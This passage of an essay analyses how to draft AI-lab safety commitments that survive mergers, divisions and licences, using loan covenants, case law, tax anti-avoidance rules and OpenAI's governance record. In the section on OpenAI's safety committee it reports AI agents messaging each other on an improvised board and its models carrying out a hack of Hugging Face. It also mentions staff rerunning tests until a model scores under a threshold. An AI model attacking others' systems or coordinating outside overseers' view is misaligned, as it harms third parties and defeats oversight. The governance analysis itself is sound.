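The terms have kept spreading. Octus' *US Leveraged Loans Pushback Debut Tracker* found that investors got a J.Crew blocker added or tightened in 20% of the American deals it followed in the first half of 2026. Conway's *H1’26 European Leveraged Loans Wrap* reports that every European buyout and full refinancing Octus reviewed in the same period had one. But widespread use doesn't necessarily make the blocker effective. Buccola and Nini's data end in June 2022, before Pluralsight and Xerox showed how to get around it.

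Cleary Gottlieb lists nine kinds of blocker, each named after the deal it is meant to stop. A drafter who works this way only responds to deals that have already been done. The specific terms are still worth having because they are clear and block the easiest ways around a commitment, but a well-advised company can see from them exactly what it has to avoid doing.

### Binding successors

A standard contract has a clause binding each party's "successors and assigns", and often one forbidding either party to assign the contract without the other's consent. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*, the Delaware judge Parsons (2013) showed how little such a clause may cover.

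Meso had been in a dispute over rights to a technology for medical tests. In 2003 it signed an agreement with Roche, the Swiss drug company, and with the business that became BioVeris, which owned the patents. The agreement said that no party could assign its rights under it "by operation of law or otherwise" without the others' written consent. Four years later Roche bought BioVeris for about $600 million without asking for Meso's consent.

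Roche used a *reverse triangular merger*. It set up a shell subsidiary and merged it into BioVeris, so that BioVeris survived with a new owner. Within months Roche had closed BioVeris's research plant and given every employee a leaving date. Meso argued that Roche had in substance just taken the patents. Parsons disagreed, because BioVeris owned the patents both before and after the merger and so had assigned nothing. He wrote that Meso could have negotiated for a change-of-control clause but had not done so.

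A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in 1991 under California law, and Parsons declined to follow it. The same wording can therefore require consent in one state but not in another, so listing mergers by type in the clause is safer than relying on either court's interpretation.

Even a merger in which the original company disappears may not count. In two earlier Delaware cases that Parsons discusses, the courts found the clauses ambiguous, asked whether the merger had hurt the other side, and let the merger stand because it hadn't. Lab A's trust has no money at stake, so it might struggle to show the usual kind of harm. That is another reason to name the events that need its consent.

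Under *Meso*, a company that survives a merger keeps its obligations, so a buyer couldn't cancel Lab A's promise just by acquiring Lab A through such a merger. But the buyer would not be bound by the promise, so it could empty Lab A, much as Roche emptied BioVeris, and do the work elsewhere. The clause needs to say that nobody can take control of Lab A without signing the promise first.

#### What labour law adds

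American labour law deals with a similar problem when a new employer takes over unionised work. In *NLRB v. Burns* (1972), a security firm won a contract to guard a plant and hired many of the previous firm's guards. The Supreme Court held that the new firm had to bargain with the guards' union but didn't inherit the old firm's agreement. In *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987), the Court applied the duty to bargain to a company that had bought much of a closed textile business's property and hired many of its workers. It looked at whether the business had substantially continued and whether most of the new company's workers had come from the old one.

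The rule is stricter when the new firm is the old one in disguise, with much the same owners, managers and business. Courts call such a firm an *alter ego* and hold it to the old agreement itself.

These doctrines come from a labour statute and wouldn't bind anyone to a safety promise, but they would be useful to legislators because they depend on who does the work, not on which contracts were transferred. Lab D, which took Lab A's weights and staff in a division, would look like an alter ego if the same people owned both. Lab C, the unrelated firm that hired most of Lab A's researchers, is closer to the employer in Burns. By analogy, it would have to negotiate over Lab A's safeguards but could end up with different ones.

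One reason for not holding Burns to the old terms was that a buyer may be willing to rescue a failing business only if it can change how the business runs. As a compromise, a safety statute could require the new company to keep the old safeguards until it has published and justified its own.

### Tying the duty to the weights

Land law has a more ambitious model, in which some promises about land bind later owners who never agreed to them. Lawyers say that such a promise *runs with the land*. In the English case *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), the buyer of the garden in Leicester Square had promised to keep it open and free of buildings. A later owner who knew about the promise wanted to build there, and the court stopped him.

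A promise that ran with the weights would be attractive because it would bind Lab B, Lab D and any buyer without each of them having to sign it. But the legal obstacles are serious. Courts have been reluctant to let restrictions follow goods as they follow land. Land stays in one place and a buyer can usually look up its restrictions in a public register, whereas weights can be in many places at once and have no register. The rules for land also usually protect someone who owns land nearby, and it isn't clear who would have the equivalent role for a model.

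Lab A can make the commitment partly follow the work by keeping ownership of the weights and granting only licences that allow use with safeguard Y and require the same term in any sublicence. If a licensee breaks the condition, Lab A may be able to sue for misuse of its intellectual property as well as for breach of contract. The strength of the intellectual property claim depends partly on whether copyright protects weights, which is uncertain. Enforcement also depends on Lab A choosing to sue, and Lab A may have wanted the release itself.

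A statute could make a safety commitment fully follow the work by putting the duty on whoever holds or runs the model, as New York's RAISE Act partly does for models operated in the state.

For a private promise, the best substitute is to forbid a situation instead of an act. The full J.Crew blocker does this by barring certain companies from *owning* an asset at any time. If the promise is "Lab A will not transfer the weights", the lab could argue that a Delaware division isn't a transfer. The wording "No company outside this promise will hold the weights" avoids that argument because it applies however a company came to hold them.

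### Making recipients sign first

Most of the problems so far come from parties that never agreed to the commitment. A clause can address this directly by requiring anyone who will receive the weights to accept the commitment in writing first. If Lab B has signed, nobody needs to prove that it is an affiliate, a successor or an alter ego to hold it to the commitment.

The rest of the *Meso* case shows how a poorly worded acceptance can leave a party's right to enforce in doubt. The 2003 deal included a licence that let Roche use the technology only in a defined field. Meso signed a page at the back saying that it would "consent to and join in" the licence. When Meso later sued Roche for selling outside the field, Roche answered that the licence named only two other companies as parties and denied rights to everyone else. An arbitration panel heard eight witnesses over four days before deciding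 that the claim didn't belong in arbitration. Parsons then found the licence ambiguous and left the question for trial. An acceptance should name the trust as a party and state that the trust can enforce it.

The licence also made 65% of the revenue BioVeris's only remedy if Roche sold outside the field, and it let Roche continue until BioVeris told it to stop. Roche estimated that it owed $1.5 million, while BioVeris thought the fee could exceed $30 million a year. Roche then bought BioVeris, the company it owed the money to. An earlier agreement had barred Roche from buying BioVeris for four years, but BioVeris could waive that restriction without anyone else's consent, and did so after three.

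Lab B's acceptance should be owed to the trust, because if it is owed only to Lab A, a single owner of both labs can make it worthless in the same way.

The trust could also sell its consent. According to Roche, Meso's founder obtained $37.5 million for one of the consents in the 2003 deal. A business can properly charge for a business right, but a trust that accepted payment for waiving safeguard Y would have failed at its job, even if it spent the money well.

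### Adding a general anti-avoidance rule

Some lenders have replaced lists of banned transactions with an *omni-blocker*, a clause that bans a result, such as new debt ranking ahead of their own, whatever steps produce it. Cleary Gottlieb reports that these clauses are rare, that no court has tested them, and that a vague one might be unenforceable.

A general rule is useful partly because it can treat several steps as one. Proskauer gives an example of a borrower that may invest only $200 in a venture outside its lenders' reach. The borrower puts in $200 of assets, and the venture borrows against them and pays the $200 back. That payment restores the borrower's allowance, so the borrower puts in another $200. The venture now holds $400 of assets despite the $200 limit. Each step is allowed if a court considers it alone. Most loan agreements don't specify whether to consider the steps separately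 or together, and some borrowers ask for a clause requiring that they be considered separately.

#### What someone has to prove

Tax authorities have more experience with general rules. The *principal-purpose test*, from the OECD's model tax treaty, denies a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that getting the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. The taxpayer still keeps the benefit if granting it would fit the treaty's purpose. *Tax Treaties and Abuse* (van den Hurk, 2021) points out that this combines a subjective test with an objective one.

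American tax law has an *economic-substance test*. Where it applies, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the effect on tax, and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

The two tests would treat Lab A's division differently. Lab D, which received the weights, is a real business, and its investors may well have wanted a company without old debts.

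| Rule | What the trust would have to show | Likely result for the division |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on transferring the weights | That a division is a transfer | Allowed |
| Economic-substance test | That the division changed nothing real apart from the safeguard, or had no other substantial purpose | Allowed |
| Principal-purpose test | That avoiding safeguard Y was reasonably one of the main purposes | Depends on the timing and the documents |
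| Effects test | That someone can now use the model without safeguard Y | Caught |

The principal-purpose test suits a safety promise better than the economic-substance test, because restructurings nearly always have some real business purpose. It is also easier to use than a Delaware court's power to block inequitable acts. The trust would only have to show that one could reasonably conclude that avoiding the promise was a principal purpose of the division. Lab A would then have to explain how the division fitted the purpose of the promise.

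An effects test is easier still for the trust to meet, because the trust needn't prove a motive. But the test also covers deals made in good faith, so Lab A needs a way to get those approved.

#### What a general rule deters

A general rule deters very little if losing only puts the company back where it started. Suppose releasing the model a year early is worth $500 million to Lab A, and Lab A sees a 30% chance of a court applying the rule. If the court would only take away the profit, Lab A still expects to gain $350 million by trying. To cancel that expected gain, the court would have to impose a penalty of about $1.2 billion on top of taking the profit, but SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

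Tax also has the advantage that the government can collect the money later, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A safety rule therefore has to work mainly by requiring Lab A to get approval before the deal, and only secondarily through punishment.

#### Uncertainty, cost and blocked deals

General rules are often criticized as unclear, and the criticism is fair. Bloomberg Tax's *Courts Worldwide Diverge in Applying the Principal Purpose Test* (2024) found few precedents for applying the test, although the agreement that spread it covers about 1,950 treaties. A small legal team could spend months arguing over whether a purpose was "principal".

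General rules also cost money. Octus estimates that lenders should be willing to give up about 0.6 percentage points of interest a year to get an omni-blocker, or about $30 million on a $1 billion loan over five years. Borrowers have mostly refused anyway, because they want to keep their refinancing options. Proskauer adds that broad restrictions can stop deals that have nothing to do with hurting lenders.

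Lab A probably keeps its weights on rented computers, so a clause that forbids any outside company to "hold" them would forbid cloud hosting. A clause can avoid this with a *safe harbour*, a published list of arrangements that are always allowed. Lab A's list might include storage with a cloud provider that can't run the model itself, and copies moved between companies that have already signed.

*Advance clearance* covers everything else. Lab A describes the deal, and the trust has perhaps 20 working days to approve it, refuse it or say what would have to change. An approval should apply only to the facts Lab A disclosed. As with doubts about wording, the safeguard stays in force until the trust decides, and the trust publishes its reasons. If the trust stalls, Lab A should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

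These replies address most of the objection about legitimate deals but only part of the objection about uncertainty, because some cases will remain doubtful. It is better for Lab A to ask about those cases beforehand than for the public to find out about them afterwards.

### Lab A's promise, redrafted

Lab A's original promise was that it "will not deploy a frontier model that reaches threshold X until safeguard Y is in place", with changes only by consent of the trust. A fuller version might have seven clauses:

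| New text | Exit it closes |
|---|---|
| 1. Until the trust confirms that safeguard Y is working, no bound company will let anyone use a covered model, except up to 50 named testers in total, for testing only. | Previews, partner access and internal use. "In total" stops Lab A from replacing the 50 testers every week. |
| 2. The bound companies are Lab A, its parent, every company that either controls, and everyone who signs under clause 4 or 5. The parent signs this promise. | Release by a sister company |
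| 3. A covered model is one that may have reached threshold X, or any model fine-tuned, distilled or otherwise derived from it. | Modified copies, and results just under the threshold |
| 4. No one else will hold or run a covered model until they have signed this promise with the trust, which can enforce it. | Sales, licences and part-owned ventures |
| 5. This promise binds every company that results from a merger, division or conversion of a bound company. No bound company will accept a new controlling owner who has not signed it. | Lab D, moves to another state, and purchases like Roche's |
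| 6. Related steps count as one. An arrangement that would let anyone use a covered model without safeguard Y breaks this promise, whatever its purpose, unless it is on the trust's published list or the trust approved it beforehand with all the material facts. | Combinations that nobody thought of |
| 7. Only the trust can agree to change these clauses, whether by amendment, merger or otherwise, and it may not take payment for agreeing. It settles doubts about their meaning and publishes its reasons. | Repeal by merger, purchased consent and self-serving interpretation |

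Clause 7 has to protect every clause, including the definitions. Cleary Gottlieb warns that if a loan agreement lets a bare majority of lenders change a blocker, the borrower can get that majority to waive it. Lab A could similarly get around clause 1 by changing the definition of a covered model, if the trust's consent were needed to change clause 1 but not the definition.

Parts of this already exist in AI law and agreements. SB 53 and the EU's rules both look beyond a single company in some cases, and OpenAI's voluntary framework can cover distilled models. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General covers "controlled affiliates" and has merger wording like that in *Avatex*. Anthropic's pre-IPO charter came closest to clause 4, but it required only notice to the trust before a sufficiently capable model was transferred, not a signature from the recipient.

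The memorandum lacks most of the other clauses. It refers to a successor to the safety committee but not to OpenAI itself, and the nonprofit's right to consent to asset sales doesn't mention licences. The memorandum also has no written-acceptance clause and no general anti-avoidance rule. The useful models for those two are still in loan agreements and tax law.

### What still gets through

Lab A could use its testers to get around these clauses. Clause 1 limits who uses the model but not what happens to its output, so fifty people could "test" the model by having it write software that Lab A then sells. Clause 3 doesn't cover this, because the software isn't a model. A rule that test output may be used only to evaluate the model would close this gap, but it would also prevent some useful work.

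Share purchases are harder to stop. If Lab A's parent is listed on a stock exchange, an investor can buy a majority of its shares from the public without the parent's consent. Clause 5 binds the companies and not their shareholders. The parent would also need a restriction in its charter, such as a rule that a large new shareholder can't vote until it has signed.

Lab C can still hire Lab A's researchers and train a new model from scratch. A court couldn't easily treat that model as derived from Lab A's, even if the researchers remember every important decision. Lab A can do little about this by contract, and California law largely prevents employers from stopping staff from joining a competitor. The only reliable solution would be a statute that applied to Lab C directly.

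Bankruptcy could undo more of the text than any of these. A court trying to raise money for Lab A's creditors might let a buyer take the weights free of the promise. The trust would have a better chance of objecting if it held its own property right, perhaps part ownership of the weights, but nobody has tested that for a model.

If someone steals the weights or Lab A publishes them by mistake, the seven clauses still bind Lab A but not the people running the model, who never agreed to them. No drafting can fix that, so a reviewer should read the promise together with Lab A's security measures.

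## Finding out who can detect and challenge avoidance

Lab A's redrafted promise still depends on someone noticing a breach while there is time to act on it. For each exit, a reviewer should ask:

1. Who would learn of it?
2. How soon would they learn?
3. Who has *standing*, the legal right to bring that particular claim to court?
4. How long do they have to sue?
5. What could a court or regulator order?

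For Lab A's original promise, most of the answers are discouraging:

| Exit | Who would learn of it, and when | Who could challenge it | What they could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B sells the model | Everyone, on launch day | The trust, if the promise lets it sue | An order to stop sales, but not to recall published weights |
| Lab A measures the model as just under X | A few staff at once, outsiders perhaps never | California's attorney general, if the threshold is in Lab A's SB 53 framework | A civil penalty |
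| Lab A divides and gives Lab D the weights | Managers and their lawyers, weeks ahead | The trust, if it finds out | An order blocking the division, if the trust asks in time |
| Lab A becomes a Nevada company | Shareholders, before they vote | Shareholders, and perhaps the trust | Probably nothing, if no dispute is in sight |

Time limits are easy to neglect, and one of them decided the biggest lawsuit so far over an AI developer's restructuring.

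### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court. He claimed they had breached a charitable trust by turning a charity into a commercial business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that he wanted the for-profit structure unwound and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust.

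The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). That question was whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so he needed the three-year period to have started no earlier than August 2021.

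OpenAI argued that the limitations period had started long before then, because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he wasn't aware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide this before trial because it depended on disputed facts.

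The jury sided with OpenAI on May 18. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

The verdict form shows that the jurors in the OpenAI trial answered only questions about the time limit for suing, The Decoder (2026) reports, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, was wrong to say the jurors had found that OpenAI is a mission-driven nonprofit. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", which understates it, because time limits protect people who invested in a company, or went to work for it, on the assumption that its structure was settled.

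The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. No ruling has been reported since. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Goldman reports that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

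### When each step starts a clock

The case is a warning for anyone watching a company restructure gradually. Suppose Lab A has three years' exposure to any claim and moves slowly:

| Date | What happens | Lab A's defence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Lab A's parent sets up Lab B "to hold future products" | Nobody has suffered any harm yet |
| January 2029 | Lab B gets a licence to the weights | This is the ordinary use of a structure that everyone has known about for two years |
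| June 2030 | Lab B sells the model without safeguard Y | The real complaint is about setting up Lab B, and time ran out in January 2030 |

A challenge can therefore be premature at one step and too late at the next. Before it spun off Ben & Jerry's, Unilever argued that the directors' worries were premature.

The trust would answer that each step is a separate breach with its own limitation period. This argument is much stronger for a promise about a specific act. If Lab A promised that nobody would use the model without Y, the sale in June 2030 breaks the promise on that day, regardless of what happened in 2027. Musk complained that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. If that happened, it happened over several years, so the jury had to consider when he should have acted. The verdict doesn't establish that the limitation period always starts at the earliest step, but a claimant would be unwise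 to rely on a later one.

A claimant is safer objecting in writing at every step and asking the company for a *tolling agreement*, in which it agrees to pause the time limit for bringing a claim while both sides wait to see what happens. If the company refuses, the claimant knows to get legal advice immediately.

### Attorneys general and federal regulators

State attorneys general have the least trouble with standing to sue. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit. California's can enforce the memorandum OpenAI signed and is the only one who can collect civil penalties under SB 53.

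Other states have brought their own lawsuits. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. The complaint relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and names Altman personally as well as OpenAI companies. In September the state asked the court for an order that would let OpenAI build new models only under outside supervision. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued in October to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

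On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents. Investigators can help detect avoidance because they can demand documents that the public will never see.

None of these officials has to act, though. An attorney general may have other priorities or want the company's jobs in the state, and a consumer protection case wouldn't by itself restore a veto that a restructuring had removed.

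### Shareholders and Anthropic's trust

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute lets shareholders of a PBC sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, owning shares worth at least $2 million is also enough.

Under the exception, about 24,100 Anthropic shares are enough to sue, worth about $2 million at the offering price of $83. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders would need 2% of a company worth $852 billion, or about $17 billion. Going public makes this kind of suit far easier to bring, which partly offsets the pressure that new investors can put on a mission lock.

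Those who can sue may still find it hard to win, because directors meet the duty if they make an informed decision, have no conflict of interest, and choose something that some sensible person would approve. Directors don't owe this duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, so someone injured by a model couldn't sue under it. A shareholder could sue to delay a profitable release, but the delay might lower the value of their own shares.

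Anthropic's trust has similarly few enforcers. Its designers wrote in 2023 that Anthropic could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough percentage of the company for long enough. They didn't specify the percentage or the period. If the trustees did nothing while Anthropic released a dangerous model, Anthropic would have little reason to sue them. Denmark's industrial foundations are better protected in this respect because a public authority supervises them.

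### Staff who report a breach

When a developer avoids a commitment without leaving a public trace, for example through a convenient test score, detection depends almost entirely on staff. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report that their developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. They can sue if they suffer retaliation. Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who reports through their anonymous internal channel.

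These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a researcher who sees colleagues rerun a test until the model scores under X, but not the corporate lawyer who drafts the plan to divide Lab A or the accountant who values the weights for sale to Lab B. The lawyer and accountant would learn of a restructuring first, yet California's general whistleblower law covers them only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law. Avoidance is often lawful, so an employee who reports that Lab A is escaping a private promise may have no protection. Lab A could fix this by promising in employment contracts that any member of staff may take such concerns to the trust.

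### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

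- letting AI systems improve themselves over and over
- building AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developers may be unable to control

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to the public's enjoyment of its surroundings. By November 13, no court had ruled on any of these claims and no defendant had filed a response.

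The parties will probably dispute standing early in the case, because a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This argument is serious because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it spends staff time countering a practice, as long as it isn't just preparing to sue.

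The order they want is much harder to get. A judge would have to halt an industry's main activity, partly because of harm that hasn't happened yet, even though legislators have chosen to regulate it with transparency rules. But the suit has an advantage over every promise discussed so far, because a developer can't escape nuisance law by reinterpreting its framework.

### OpenAI's first year under the attorneys general's conditions

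OpenAI made 20 concessions to get its 2025 restructuring past the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so its first year is a good test of what outsiders can monitor. Not For Private Gain went through the conditions one by one in September 2026:

| Assessment | Number of conditions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Partially compliant, uncertain or not yet due | 4 |

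The most important result is the large number of "presumed" entries. Lawyers who have followed the deal closely could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the conditions. They presumed compliance with eight others because they had seen no sign of a breach, but they had no way to check. The attorneys general may know more, since OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly, but nothing about those meetings is public.

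OpenAI also hasn't published the contract that gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee its approval right, or the agreement under which the company supplies the nonprofit with staff and resources. It must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October, and none had appeared by early September.

#### The safety committee

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is the testimony of the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in Musk's case. He said the committee had caused other delays, besides the two it formally requested, by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company hadn't pushed back. This shows that the committee uses its power, but we can't tell how hard the decisions were because OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were delayed or why.

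The hack of the AI platform Hugging Face in July was a harder test. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 12. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the test involved, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. OpenAI says that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but that oversight couldn't begin until the company had noticed the attack.

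A lack of staff may be part of the problem. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

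OpenAI's agreement with Delaware gives the nonprofit access to the company's employees, so OpenAI could argue that the nonprofit doesn't need a separate staff. Using the company's employees is cheaper and gives the committee people who know the models, but the committee then relies on people whose careers depend on the company it is checking.

#### The second independent director

On September 9 the nonprofit met one of the conditions by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, as the second director who doesn't sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, says OpenAI did the bare minimum at the last minute and suggests the appointment was a public relations move after the hack.

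The appointment came several weeks before the deadline, so that criticism is too harsh on the timing. OpenAI also chose a safety expert, which the conditions didn't require. The complaint about numbers is fair, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

The critics don't always agree. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, while Not For Private Gain rates it compliant with the condition that the mission stay the same. Both could be right, because the first is about the wording of OpenAI's mission statement and the second is about the restructuring agreements. A reviewer should always check which text a critic is assessing.

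OpenAI has asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. Its critics respond that the company's own reforms are still voluntary.

#### What the lawsuit revealed

Much of this information became public only because Musk sued. Kolter and Taylor testified under oath, and documents from the case revealed a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and another director held personal stakes in Cerebras. Musk's claim failed because it was late, but the public has arguably learned more about OpenAI's governance from it than from the reporting conditions so far.

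### Penalties beside the stakes

The 2026 revenue figure that Lévesque cites for Anthropic works out to about $122 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic earns SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million in 12 minutes. If a court imposed the maximum for a hundred separate violations, the total would still be less than a day's revenue.

The people making the decisions also have a lot of money at stake. Brockman revealed at trial that his share of OpenAI is worth about $30 billion, or 30,000 times the maximum penalty. The size of the fine is unlikely to change a decision about a major release, though the bad publicity may hurt and investors may worry about what else a regulator will find.

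Musk's claim for $150 billion, nearly a fifth of OpenAI's value, was on the right scale, but he recovered nothing. Few claimants could afford to bring a case like that.

### Why notice and consent matter more than damages

Musk tried to stop OpenAI's conversion before the trial and failed, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, seven months before the jury met. If Musk had won in May 2026, the judge would have had to decide whether to take apart a company worth $852 billion, whose employees and investors had already received shares in the new structure. Judges are reluctant to do that. Ordering a payment to the charity would have been easier, but it wouldn't have restored the charity's power over AGI.

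A consent right avoids most of this because it puts the burden of delay on the company. Lab A can't properly complete a deal until the trust agrees, and if it tries to go ahead anyway, the trust can ask a court to enforce a clear term. If the trust only had a right to damages, it would have to prove, after the model was already on sale, a financial loss that it doesn't have.

Advance notice is weaker, but it lets someone use the rights they already hold. OpenAI's nonprofit must give 21 days' notice of some decisions, which is very little time to read a merger plan, hire experts and get a hearing. Lab A could add an eighth clause to its promise:

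> Lab A will give the trust the full plan for any step that could change who holds, runs or controls a covered model, and no bound company will take that step for 60 days afterwards. The time limit for any claim starts only when the trust receives the plan. The trust may ask a court to stop the step without proving financial loss, and Lab A will pay its reasonable legal costs.

The sentence about time limits addresses Musk's problem. Delaware lets the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 agree to allow up to 20 years for claims, though other states may be stricter. The sentence about financial loss is there because Ben & Jerry's couldn't block the Israeli sale without showing irreparable harm. A court doesn't have to accept such a term, but Delaware judges often give it weight.

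Lab A might object that easier lawsuits will invite abuse. Savitt accused Musk of using his claims as a weapon against a competitor, and a rival able to enforce a safety clause could delay a harmless product for months. The clause limits that risk by giving the right to sue to a trust with no commercial interest in the outcome. But the trustees might do nothing, so the promise should also name a substitute, such as an independent safety organisation, that receives the same plan and can sue if the trust hasn't acted within 30 days.
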